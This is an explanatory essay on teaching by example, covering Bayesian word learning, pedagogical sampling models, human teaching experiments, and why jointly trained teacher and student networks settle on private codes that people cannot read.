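# Why Neural Networks and People Choose Different Examples When They Teach, and What This Means for Interpreting Machine Agents

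## Teaching by example and the question about human limitations

Teaching by example means conveying a concept by showing instances of it, without defining it. A parent teaching the word "dog" might point out a poodle, a terrier and the neighbour's Labrador, and the child works out what the word covers. The choice of instances matters because a child who sees only Dalmatians has good reason to think that "dog" means one spotted breed. A sensible teacher therefore varies the breeds.

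Two neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) can also teach each other in this way, often with examples that no person could follow. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers train a teaching network and a learning network together, and the teacher comes to convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe and "Siamese cat" with a picture of a hippo. The learner still gives the right answer because the joint training also taught it to read the giraffe as "dog". *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (OpenAI, 2018), an account by the same three researchers for general readers, uses llamas and motorcycles instead of the giraffe. In the team's experiments, networks trained together used examples that the researchers could not connect to the concept being taught.

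### Concepts, examples and belief

A *concept* is what the student should learn, such as the meaning of a word, the outline of a rectangle or the rule "red things". An *example* is a single item shown to the student, such as a picture or a point inside the rectangle. The *teacher* knows the concept and picks the examples, and the *student* infers the concept from them. Either may be a person, a computer model of a person or a network. The teacher's rule for choosing examples and the student's way of interpreting them together make up a *teaching protocol*. The giraffe protocol is a *private code*, which means that it works for one teacher and student pair, but an outsider could not recognise any link between the examples and the concept. Learning theorists ran into the same problem when they tried to define ideal teaching mathematically, and they call it "coding tricks" or collusion.

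How does a student get from a few examples to a concept at all? Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, worked through the case of a child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian named Max runs by. The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or the front half of a dog. Their answer has three ingredients:

- The *prior* is what the learner takes to be likely before seeing any example. It includes which meanings the learner considers at all; most people give "front half of a dog" no chance.
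- The *likelihood* is how probable the examples would be if a given meaning were the right one.
- The *posterior* is the learner's belief in each meaning after seeing the examples.

Bayes' rule connects them. For a candidate meaning h and a set of examples X,

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / (the sum of P(X | h′) × P(h′) over every candidate h′).

In Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the examples are random draws from a concept with K members, each draw has probability 1/K, and n draws have probability (1/K)^n. As consistent examples accumulate, small concepts therefore quickly become more probable relative to large ones, which Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle.

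An invented example shows how strong the effect is. A world has 1,000 animals, including 100 dogs, 10 of which are Dalmatians, and a learner starts out 90% sure that a new word refers to dogs.

| Candidate meaning | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After four Dalmatians | After four dogs of other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 5% | 36% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Dogs | 90% | 64% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
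| Animals | 5% | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The second, third and fourth Dalmatians don't rule out any meaning that the first left open. They still change the learner's mind, because four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered every dog. A Labrador, a golden retriever, a poodle and a basset hound would instead lead the learner to conclude that it does cover every dog. So a parent teaching the word "dog" is right to vary the breeds for a student who interprets examples this way.

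The likelihoods in the table assume random draws, but a teacher chooses examples deliberately. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, point out that all the examples that fit a rule belong to it equally, but those that eliminate rival rules are far more helpful. In their model of teaching, which the next section covers, the student can take into account that the teacher is trying to help.

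The private code also fits this scheme, though somewhat awkwardly. A student that reads a giraffe as "dog" behaves as if the likelihood of a giraffe picture, given the concept "dog", were close to 1. Bayes' rule allows this. If the teacher does show giraffes for dogs, the student's inference is correct, so teaching can be unreadable even when neither the teacher nor the student reasons badly.

### What it means to train a network

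In Milli and colleagues' setup, the teacher network receives the true concept and the student's current guess, then outputs an example. The student network receives the example and outputs a new guess. This repeats for a fixed number of examples, often only two.

A *loss function* then turns the gap between the guess and the truth into a single number, the error. For rectangles, Milli and colleagues described each concept by the positions of its left, bottom, right and top edges, and added up the squared differences. If the true rectangle is (0, 0, 6, 4) and the student's guess is (0, 1, 6, 2), the error is 0 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. Training uses *gradient descent*, which works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each adjustable number in a network would reduce the error, then moves all the numbers a little in the directions that reduce it. This repeats over many concepts until the error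 stops falling. *Joint training* applies gradient descent to teacher and student at the same time, with one shared error.

That error depends only on the student's guesses and the truth, not on what the examples look like. A protocol that conveys "dog" with two breeds of dog scores the same as one that conveys it with a giraffe if the student answers equally well, so training does not favor the protocol that people could follow.

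### Two measures of interpretable teaching

Milli and colleagues noted that researchers have no agreed definition of "interpretable", and they used two measures in the hope that the pair would be more robust than either alone. The first is how closely the teacher's examples resemble those a person would naturally choose. The second is whether human students learn the concept from the teacher's examples.

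In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all of them. Another 295 people then saw single necklaces, without knowing where they came from, and tried to identify the patterns. They identified the most from necklaces made by human teachers, fewer from those made by a model teacher, and the fewest from random valid necklaces. The model teacher favoured examples that would raise an idealised learner's belief in the right patterns. Human teachers tended to place the patterns one after another from the left, as if they expected the learner to read the necklace like a line of text. The standard model did not include this assumption.

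But a teacher can resemble a person and still teach people badly. In one of the 2017 tasks, the concept was a set of lines whose lengths cluster around two values, and the natural strategy is to show one line from each cluster. The trained teacher network did roughly that. Of the 60 people tested, those who saw its examples got 18% of the concepts right on average, against 8% for those who saw random examples. The network's examples were sensible for a student with a different prior, but many participants seem to have assumed a single cluster and so took lines of in-between length to be good members of the concept.

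Conversely, examples that represent a category poorly might still teach it well. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues had 600 people learn to sort lines by length into two categories that blur into each other near the middle. A computer picked some of the training sets. For a simulated learner that retrieves only a few memories when it decides, the best set was two tight clumps of lines, both far from the boundary. This set represents the categories poorly because it leaves out every difficult case, yet people who trained on it did best. The result shows that a good training set need not be a representative sample. It doesn't directly show that the two measures diverge, because the study measured learning and not what a human teacher would have picked. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) went further from ordinary teaching. They had four chess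 grandmasters, all current or former world champions, study positions that illustrate ideas drawn from a chess-playing AI system, and the grandmasters then got better at solving such positions. With four participants, the study is a proof of concept, as the researchers say.

Human-made examples worked better in the necklace study and computer-picked ones did well in the line study, probably because the machines' models of their students differed in quality. In the line study, Patil and colleagues had fitted their simulated learner to data from real people. The model teacher in the necklace study was designed for an idealised reader, and the human teachers knew something about actual readers that was missing from the model. If this is right, success with people depends on how well the teacher's model of the student fits, and imitating a human teacher is one way to get a good model.

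Resemblance is also a difficult standard because people do not all teach alike. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed 24 adults families of invented creatures that shade gradually from one extreme form to another, and asked which they would use to teach a newcomer. When allowed one example, people chose the exact midpoint in 26.4% of trials and each of the two extremes in 12.5%. When allowed two, they chose examples further from the middle, most often the two extremes. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, found three distinct strategies among people who taught a robot a simpler concept, a cut-off point on a scale. In theory, two examples are enough to teach this, one just on either side of the cut-off. According to the lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory*, none of the human teachers in that experiment began at the boundary.

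So the "natural" strategy has to be measured, and it can differ from the most efficient one. Milli and colleagues could cite experiments for the claim that people teach a rectangle by its opposite corners. For some of their other tasks, they relied more on their own sense of what is intuitive.

### Which limitations are fundamental?

At the end of their paper, Milli and colleagues asked why people and networks arrive at such different protocols. One explanation, they suggested, is that people have limitations that networks lack. The idea is that two networks trained jointly have too much freedom, because they can converge on any code that works, which most people can't do.

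Milli and colleagues tested one human limitation, the inability to optimise jointly. Although people do adapt to each other, a human student normally arrives with a settled way of reading examples, and the teacher has to work with it. They imitated this by training the student on random examples, then holding it fixed while they trained the teacher. This teacher's examples were closer to the natural strategies than those from joint training. People also learned more from them than from random examples, though the team did not test jointly trained examples on people. They also named two limitations that they had not isolated. A human teacher and student never have perfectly matching priors, and neither has a perfect model of the other. They left open "which of these limitations are fundamental for the emergence of interpretable teaching protocols".

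Two further candidates are that people have limited memories and that they deal with many different partners, so a code that suits one partner is of little use with the next. Researchers who study communication between networks had already tried limiting memory and the number of symbols a network may use. Milli and colleagues doubted that a limit on symbols would carry over to teaching by example, because the format of an example is usually fixed already. A point on a plane, for instance, is two coordinates, whatever the teacher means by it.

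"Fundamental" could mean several things, and each calls for different evidence. A limitation would be *necessary* if readable teaching never arose without it, just as there would be no human life without water and oxygen, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003). One clear case of readable teaching between parties who lack the limitation would refute this claim. A limitation would be *sufficient* if imposing it always produced readable teaching, and one pair that had the limitation and still used a private code would refute that. The weakest claim is that a limitation *helps*, by making readable teaching more common or more complete. Comparing teaching with and without the limitation can support this claim, and a single exception would not refute it.

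The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in his 1965 account of causes, also described a case in between, in which a factor cannot produce an effect alone but is an indispensable part of a combination that does, even though other combinations would also have produced it. Holding the student fixed looks like a factor of this kind, because it had to be combined with training the student on ordinary examples. If researchers froze a student network at its random starting values, a teacher trained against it could learn only to exploit the student's meaningless way of reading examples. Training on ordinary examples was not enough alone either. When Milli and colleagues trained the student on them first and then switched to joint training, the protocols were no more interpretable than those from joint training throughout.

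Watching people teach cannot show which limitations make their teaching readable, because people have all of them at once. A limitation might be present whenever teaching is readable and still contribute nothing to it. With networks, an experimenter can impose one limitation at a time. In the 2017 experiments, for example, the student was fixed, but the teacher could still try out examples on it throughout training. This gave the teacher far better information about its student than any human teacher has.

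The answer may also depend on the measure. In the task with two clusters of line lengths, fixing the student was enough to bring the teacher close to the natural strategy, but people who learned from that teacher still got more than 80% of the concepts wrong.

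## How people choose examples for a learner

The table for the word "dog" assumed that a speaker draws examples at random from all dogs. If a student assumed the examples were chosen in some other way, the same four Dalmatians would support a different conclusion. Shafto and colleagues built their 2014 model of teaching around this dependence. In the model, a teacher decides which examples to show and a student decides what they mean, and to do this well, each needs some idea of how the other will decide.

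### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

In *weak sampling*, someone picks an object at random from everything available and then correctly says whether it belongs to the concept. A speaker thinking of "cat" might pick a desk and say that it isn't a cat. The concept doesn't affect which object is picked, so a labelled object can rule out some meanings but can't change how likely the remaining ones are relative to each other. In the invented world of 1,000 animals, a student who assumed weak sampling would learn nothing from hearing the new word used for four Dalmatians. All three meanings, "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals", fit these examples, so the student's beliefs would stay at 5%, 90% and 5%.

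In *strong sampling*, someone picks at random from the members of the concept only, as in the table for "dog".

In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher who knows the concept picks examples in proportion to how strongly they would lead the student to it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses even numbers to illustrate how this differs from random sampling. Three random draws from a list of even numbers are equally likely to be 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. A teacher would be unlikely to choose 2, 2, 2, because a student might well conclude that the concept is the number 2.

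People do notice how examples are chosen. *Sampling assumptions*, a textbook chapter, describes another experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, which used a collection of objects on a table. In one version, a teacher picks out three blue circles and calls them "wugs". In the other, the teacher picks only one, the learner picks two more blue circles, and the teacher confirms that these are wugs too. Learners see the same three labelled objects in both versions, but they were much more likely to restrict the word to blue circles when the teacher had picked all three.

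### Two linked equations

Write T(X | h) for the probability that the teacher shows the examples X when the concept is h, and S(h | X) for the student's belief in h after seeing X. The model of Shafto and colleagues then consists of two equations:

T(X | h) ∝ S(h | X)^α

S(h | X) = T(X | h) × P(h) / (the sum of T(X | h′) × P(h′) over every candidate h′)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The teacher's equation gives each set of examples a weight, and dividing each weight by the total gives a probability. The student's equation is again Bayes' rule, but the likelihood is now the probability that the teacher would choose those examples instead of the probability of drawing them at random.

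The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the teacher favors the best examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks uniformly at random among all the examples that fit the concept. When α is 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would leave the student twice as confident in the right concept. As α grows, the teacher comes closer to showing only the best examples.

Shafto and colleagues point out that showing only the best examples is a fragile policy, because which examples are best depends on the student's prior, and a teacher can be wrong about that. The adults in *When teaching breaks down*, for example, chose high-quality examples but failed to address some hypotheses that their learners found plausible. A teacher with a moderate α spreads the choice over several good sets of examples. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout.

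Each equation needs the answer to the other. Shafto and colleagues get around this by repeated substitution, or fixed-point iteration:

1. Start with some rule for choosing examples, such as random draws.
2. Work out what a student would believe who expects examples chosen by that rule.
3. Work out what a teacher would choose who faces that student.
4. Go back to step 2 with the teacher's new choices, and stop when the probabilities no longer change.

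On the first pass, the student in step 2 is a *literal learner*, who treats the examples as ordinary instances. On later passes, the student is a *pedagogic learner*, who assumes that someone chose the examples to teach. The model describes the result that such reasoning would eventually produce. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people carry out these steps mentally, and people might reach the same result in another way.

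### An example with six intervals

In a small example of how the equations work, the concepts are the six intervals within the numbers 1, 2 and 3: 1 alone, 2 alone, 3 alone, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3. The student considers all six equally likely. The teacher shows two numbers from the interval being taught, one after the other, and may show the same number twice.

If the concept is the whole numbers from 1 to 3, two random draws have nine equally likely outcomes. Two of these, 1 then 3 and 3 then 1, include both endpoints, so random sampling shows both 2/9 of the time, or about 22%.

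If a literal learner sees 1 and then 3, only the interval 1 to 3 is possible, so the learner is certain. If it sees 1 and then 2, two intervals remain possible. The interval 1 to 2 would produce that pair with probability 1/4 and the interval 1 to 3 with probability 1/9, so the learner's belief in 1 to 3 is (1/9) ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 4/13, or about 31%. The learner believes in 1 to 3 even less after seeing the same number twice, because a one-number interval would produce that result every time.

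A teacher with α = 1 chooses each pair in proportion to these beliefs. The beliefs add up to about 3.46 over the nine pairs, and the two endpoint pairs contribute 2 of that. The teacher therefore shows both endpoints about 58% of the time (2 ÷ 3.46).

| Numbers shown for the interval 1 to 3 | Random draws | Literal learner's belief in 1 to 3 | Teacher's choice after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints, in either order | 22.2% | 100% | 57.8% |
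| The middle number and one endpoint | 44.4% | 31% | 35.5% |
| The same number twice | 33.3% | 7% or 8% | 6.7% |

With α = 2, a single round would bring the endpoints to 83%. With α = 1, further rounds bring them to 72%, then 79%, then 93% after ten rounds, and they eventually approach 100%. The percentage keeps rising because the student's interpretation changes too. A student who expects help takes 1 and then 2 to mean the interval 1 to 2, since a teacher of the longer interval would probably have shown the 3. This makes the pair an even worse way to teach the longer interval, so a teacher who anticipates it uses the pair less.

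### Many solutions, and what selects one

The teacher in this case chooses sensible examples partly because the calculation started with sensible examples. The equations require only that the teacher and student suit each other, and a great many teacher-student pairs do.

Suppose the teacher and student divide the nine pairs of numbers among the six intervals, with at least one pair for each interval. The teacher picks among an interval's pairs with equal probability, and the student, on seeing a pair, is certain which interval it stands for. Both equations then hold exactly for any α above 0, whichever division they use. There are 1,905,120 such divisions, but only nine are readable, with every pair inside its interval. One of the others is a private code in which the teacher shows 2 twice to convey "1 to 3" and shows 1 and then 3 to convey "2 alone".

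Shafto and colleagues note that their equations have multiple solutions and that fixing the teacher's starting distribution is enough to select one. They start from the way examples would arise if nobody were teaching. This means weak sampling when the teacher may also show things outside the concept, and strong sampling when only members are allowed. This starting point permanently rules out examples that contradict the concept, such as a giraffe labeled "dog". Their probability starts at 0 and stays there because the later steps only multiply and rescale it.

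*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with two concepts and two examples. To illustrate with dogs, the concepts could be "Dalmatians" and "dogs", and the teacher could show either a Dalmatian or a poodle. A literal learner who sees the Dalmatian gives each concept a probability of 1/2. In the next rounds of reasoning, the learner's belief in "Dalmatians" rises to 3/4, then 5/6, and continues towards certainty, because a teacher who meant all dogs would have shown the poodle.

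Yang and colleagues score a teacher and student by the average probability that the student infers the concept the teacher intended. In this case the score is 2/3 after one round and approaches 1 with more rounds. The score is also 1 whenever both use the same one-to-one code, including the one in which a poodle means "Dalmatians" and a Dalmatian means "dogs". If only one of them uses that reversed code, the score is 0.

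In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) studied how the starting point affects the solution when α = 1 and the student finds all concepts equally likely. They proved that repeated substitution always settles on a solution if every example is linked to at least one concept and every concept to at least one example. They also worked out which starting points lead to the same solution when there are as many examples as concepts. Making one example more popular for all concepts at once doesn't change the solution, which depends on whether an example is tied more closely to one concept than to another.

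In this model, readable teaching depends on the teacher and learner starting with shared associations between examples and concepts that an outsider would recognise. People get these associations from ordinary experience of words and things, but two networks that begin with random values don't have them.

### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested whether people teach as the model predicts. In their rectangle game, the teacher sees a rectangle on a square board and marks points to help a student work out where it is. Points inside the rectangle appear as green circles and points outside as red Xs. The model predicts that a teacher marking two points inside will choose opposite corners, much as it predicts the endpoints of an interval. It predicts that points outside will be just beyond the edge, since these rule out the most other possible rectangles.

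Seventy-three undergraduates took part, and none had a real partner. Eighteen taught first, marking two points for each of 30 rectangles, and then played the student. To compare rectangles of different sizes, the researchers divided each into a 3-by-3 grid and counted points per unit of area. The corners had a share of .87, compared with .50 for random clicking. They also divided the area outside each rectangle into a near, a middle and a far band. The near band had a share of .97, compared with about a third for random clicking. Milli and colleagues later used the corner strategy as their standard for networks that teach rectangles.

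The results for students were more mixed. Another 26 people only played the student, and the researchers told them that a teacher had chosen the points. The remaining 29, a comparison group, chose two points themselves and then found out whether the points were inside.

When both points were inside, people who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while the comparison group did not show this preference. They also placed the edge of the rectangle close to points outside it. But when one point was inside and the other outside, only those who had taught first tended to put the inside point in a corner. Those who had not taught did the opposite, like the comparison group. Shafto and colleagues suggest that teaching gives people a store of typical examples, so that as students they don't have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch.

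The comparison group also chose their own points, so this is a weak test of how believing in a teacher affects learners. A second experiment by the same team separated the effect of that belief from the effect of how the examples were chosen. First, 28 people chose three of 27 cards to teach a category of lines whose lengths clustered around an average. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts, whereas random draws would mostly produce three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged which other lines belonged to the category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random cards. In both groups, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that the cards were random.

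People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards drew the category more narrowly, whichever kind of cards they saw. People therefore learned different things from the same examples depending on where they thought the examples came from. Those who saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them drew the narrowest category. Random cards tend to lie close together, and these people thought the teacher had kept them close on purpose.

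A student who rightly trusts the teacher needs far fewer examples. A student who assumes weak sampling needs six particular points, two inside a rectangle and four outside, to be certain of the rectangle, while one who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two.

### Why people start far from the boundary

People marked the boundary closely in the rectangle game, but in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where the concept was a cut-off point on a scale, they started with examples far from the cut-off. The 31 participants arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler by how easily one hand could pick them up, and labelled each object as graspable or not. They then taught the distinction to a humanlike robot by holding up one photograph at a time. The participants did not know that the robot, which followed their movements with its gaze, was learning nothing.

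The participants used three strategies:

- In the *extreme* strategy (14 people), the teacher began with objects from both ends of the scale and worked inwards.
- In the *linear* strategy (14 people), the teacher moved along the scale in one direction.
- In the *positive-only* strategy (3 people), the teacher showed only graspable objects. All three were free to speak naturally, and they explained to the robot why it could grasp each object.

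Twenty people started with the object they considered the most graspable and six with the least graspable. On average they showed about eight cards. When asked why they had not started near the cut-off, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. The counts are approximate because Khan and colleagues sorted people mainly by their first two cards and reassigned two people by hand.

Two cards close to the cut-off, one on each side, are enough only for a student who already knows which feature matters. A toothbrush and a building also differ in colour, weight and price, and a student might think the lesson is about any of these. Khan and colleagues used this to explain the extreme strategy. Their model student considers rules about many features, one feature per rule, and picks at random among the rules that fit the examples so far. After two examples close to the cut-off, few rules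 about graspability still fit, but many rules about irrelevant features do, so the student will probably pick one of those. After two extreme examples, many rules about graspability still fit. Most of them put the cut-off in slightly the wrong place, but they are about the right feature.

The trade-off has an exact solution. Put the relevant feature on a scale from 0 to 1, with the cut-off at 1/2, and let c stand for the total range of surviving rules about irrelevant features. The best positive example then lies at

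a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2,

and the best negative example at 1 − a. With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is 1/2, so the teacher should start right at the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, c is 3 on average and a is 0.94, close to the end of the scale. As the lesson continues, fewer and fewer irrelevant features happen to fit all the examples, c shrinks, and the best examples move inwards. The people who used the extreme strategy moved inwards too.

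On this account, people who start at the extremes are still choosing examples to suit the student, but they assume the student is considering more hypotheses than the simple theory includes. This would also explain the different result in the rectangle game, where the plain board makes it obvious that only position matters. Shafto and colleagues found another reason to avoid the boundary when they applied their model to an older experiment, in which people taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart. Once they assumed that the student perceives the shapes imprecisely, the model also predicted that teachers would choose examples away from the boundary. Neither explanation accounts for the 14 people who went along the ruler, and Khan and colleagues left that strategy for future work.

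### Order and layout

Shafto and colleagues' experiments presented all the examples together, and their model ignores order, but human teachers care about it. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "anything in square brackets". The teachers favoured near misses, such as a string with an opening bracket but no closing one. They often made a near miss by slightly changing a string that fitted the rule, so 1234 might come straight after 12345.

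Of the 130 groups of similar strings, 102 began with a string that fitted the rule. People did not pair examples this way in the rectangle game, where they put points outside the rectangle near its edge but not next to a point inside it. Ouyang and Frank take this as a sign that people may teach complex concepts differently from simple ones.

Ouyang and Frank also compared two model students on the examples people chose. The pedagogic learner generally gave the right rule a higher probability than the literal learner did, sometimes by a wide margin (.80 against .25). It had no advantage at α = 1, however, and they suggest that people may choose examples more strictly than that value implies. Each model student chose among only three rules, so the comparison is little evidence of how either would cope with a realistic range of hypotheses.

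The necklace study by Ham and colleagues shows that the layout within a single example matters as well. Suppose a teacher has to convey the patterns 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 are the two bead colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but the first is also consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second with 46. A pedagogical sampler is therefore more likely to choose the first, plainer necklace, although plainness itself is not part of the model. The human teachers' necklaces fitted this model better than one that picks any valid necklace at random.

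People made even simpler necklaces than the model did. To teach 00, 100 and 101, they tended to string the patterns together in order and then fill the space left at the end, as in 00 100 101 00. The model preferred 100 0000 101, which repeats 00 in the middle, so a learner can't read off the three patterns one after another. Ham and colleagues found that pedagogical sampling fitted people's choices better than either a preference for simple necklaces or a left-to-right preference alone. Combining pedagogical sampling with the left-to-right preference gave the best fit, which suggests that people reason about the learner and also rely on an expectation they already share with the learner, that necklaces are read from left to right.

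Learners did better with human-made necklaces on two tests, naming the patterns and making new necklaces that contained them, although they did not know who or what had made each necklace. Necklaces from the standard model beat random ones only on naming. Even with the human advantage, people recovered only about one pattern out of three on average from a single necklace, slightly fewer than an idealised literal learner would. Ham and colleagues did not give learners any necklaces from the improved model, so the left-to-right layout is a plausible but unestablished reason for the human advantage.

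### Examples that sum up a category

Perhaps teachers do not need to think about the student's rival hypotheses, and only look for a few examples that sum up the category well. In February 2026, Qiu and colleagues compared four rules for choosing such examples with the choices 24 adults made from families of invented creatures. The rules measure similarity using the internal features of networks trained to recognise images.

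- *Prototypicality* picks the creatures that are most similar, on average, to the whole family.
- *Joint representativeness* picks a set such that every creature in the family has a close match in the set.
- *Diversity* picks creatures that are as different from one another as possible.
- The *combined* rule adds the scores for joint representativeness and diversity.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how much each rule's choices differed from each person's on two scores, the distance from the middle of the family and the spread of the set. The table gives the average error for the vision transformer, the network that matched people better overall, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

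| Rule | Two examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypicality | .425 | .517 |
| Joint representativeness | .117 | .033 |
| Diversity | .180 | .039 |
| Combined | .063 | .040 |

Prototypicality did badly because it picks near-duplicates from the middle. The combined rule fit best with two examples, and with three the other rules were nearly tied. For the older type of network, joint representativeness fit best with two examples and the combined rule with three. Across the study, joint representativeness, alone or combined with diversity, described people best. But the sample was small, and a rule can match people on both scores without picking the same creatures.

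When people could show three creatures, they most often chose the two extremes and the midpoint. The combined rule picks the same set. Pedagogical sampling makes aatching choice in a very similar task with lines, favouring a short, a medium and a long one. The rules that Qiu and colleagues tested don't take a student or rival concepts into account, so this choice alone cannot show whether the teacher was thinking about a learner.

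Other experiments suggest that teachers sometimes choose examples for their effect on the learner. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people while they taught, and found that a model that selects evidence this way described their examples best. But Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) found in *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* that people also fall back on rules of thumb to save mental effort.

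## Why networks trained together settle on private codes

Two networks that start from random values share no associations between examples and concepts, and joint training rewards them for any agreement that works.

### Joint training step by step

Milli and colleagues train the teacher and student networks together on batches of lessons. For each batch, they draw a set of concepts at random and start the student's guess for each at zero. At each step, the teacher sees the concept and the latest guess and gives an example, and the student guesses again, with the earlier examples still in memory. After the last example, gradient descent adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the total error over the batch, and a new batch begins.

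To update the teacher, gradient descent computes how the student's guess would change if the example changed slightly, then adjusts the teacher to produce a more useful example. The teacher therefore adapts to how the student currently responds to each example, while the student adapts to the examples the teacher currently shows.

An invented case with two concepts, "dog" and "cat", and one picture of each animal shows where this can lead. Let p be the probability that the teacher shows the matching picture, and q the probability that the student takes a picture at face value. The student answers correctly if both follow the natural code or both reverse it, so the success rate is

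pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Raising p improves this rate only if q is above 1/2, and raising q improves it only if p is above 1/2. Suppose the random starting values are p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. The student is slightly more likely to read a picture the wrong way round than the right way, so training makes the teacher slightly more likely to show the wrong picture, which then pushes the student further toward the reversed reading. With a step size of 0.5, the success rate goes from 50% to 52%, 58%, 82% and then 100%, by which point the pair has a perfect code in which a cat means "dog". In this case, training leads to the natural code if the starting values of p and q add up to more than 1, and to the reversed code if they add up to less. When the starting values are random, each outcome is equally likely.

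### An encoder and a decoder

An encoder turns a message into a signal, and a decoder turns the signal back into the message. In joint training, the concept is the message and the example is the signal. The teacher network learns to encode while the student network learns to decode. Engineers train autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, in much the same way.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, also treat the student as a decoder and show that the decoder determines which examples are good. One of their students estimates the slope of a line through the origin but shrinks its estimates towards zero, a common precaution against noisy data. Suppose the true slope is 2. The point (1, 2) is a truthful example, but a student with a shrinkage weight of 0.5 would estimate a slope of 1.33 from it. To get the student to 2, the teacher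 has to show the point (1, 3), which isn't on the line. This student's way of reading examples is fixed in advance, whereas in joint training it can change too.

With ten concepts and ten pictures, a teacher can assign a different picture to each concept in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Every assignment gives zero error if the student learns the matching dictionary. Only one, the natural code, pairs every concept with the picture that depicts it. A code drawn at random would match one concept to its natural picture on average, and about 37% of the codes match none. If two pairs of networks each drew their code at random, a student from one pair would understand a teacher from the other on one concept in ten on average, the same as guessing. The natural code is rarer still with 100 pictures, because the teacher can then assign different pictures to the ten concepts in about 6 × 10^19 ways.

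Networks tend to learn smooth codes, in which similar concepts get similar examples, more easily than other codes, so training probably reaches some codes more often than others. But a smooth code need not be a natural one. In the rectangle task of Milli and colleagues, the teacher sends two points, which contain four numbers, and a rectangle has four edges. A simple code copies the position of each edge into one of the four numbers. There are 24 such codes, and the two points are opposite corners of the rectangle in only four of them. In the other 20, at least one number that an onlooker would take for a horizontal position gives the height of an edge. The teacher could also shift every point three units to the right, and the student could learn to subtract three. The error in this task depended only on the student's final guess, so the first point did not have to make sense alone.

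### Dialogue agents that needed restrictions

When Milli and colleagues wrote their paper, other researchers were reporting that networks trained to cooperate invented languages that people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested how readily this happens, using a question-and-answer game. Each of the game's 64 objects is a different combination of one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid. One network, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, has to name two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape, without seeing it. The questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. They do this twice, and then the questioner guesses. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Both networks get a reward of 1 if both attributes are right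 and −10 otherwise.

Kottur and colleagues trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. They wanted to know whether the pair's language was *compositional*, meaning that it had separate symbols for separate attributes, as English has separate words for "blue" and "square". A pair with such a language can describe a blue square even if it has never seen one. The researchers tried three settings, and the pair answered perfectly on the training objects in each.

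| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each network had 64 symbols to use, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified each object with a two-symbol code. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The two networks had no codes for objects they had not seen.

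With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the pair had enough for a compositional language with one symbol for each of the three attributes and each of the twelve attribute values. They developed a different code, in which the questioner's first symbol conveyed the whole task and the answerer used combinations of two symbols to pick out one of the 16 possible answers. Individual symbols had no stable meaning of their own. The pair developed a language with one question symbol for each attribute and answers that meant the same in both rounds only in the most restricted setting, where the answerer had just four symbols and could not tell the first round from the second.

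A count of the possible answers suggests that those restrictions worked by ruling out every perfect code that was not compositional. They did not make the reward favour readable codes over other perfect ones. Suppose that the task alone determines which two questions the questioner asks. The answerer has four symbols and two rounds, so it can give 16 different pairs of answers, exactly as many as there are pairs of values to convey. This leaves no room for synonyms or for information about the third attribute. Each question symbol has to serve two different tasks that share only one attribute, so its answer can depend only on that attribute. Every code that is perfect for all 64 objects is therefore compositional.

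There are still 82,944 of these compositional codes, because it is arbitrary which symbol is used to ask about colour and whether 1 means blue or purple. An outsider could not guess which code is in use, but could work it out from a few conversations. Kottur and colleagues cut the number of answer symbols and removed the memory in the same step, so their results don't show what either change would do alone.

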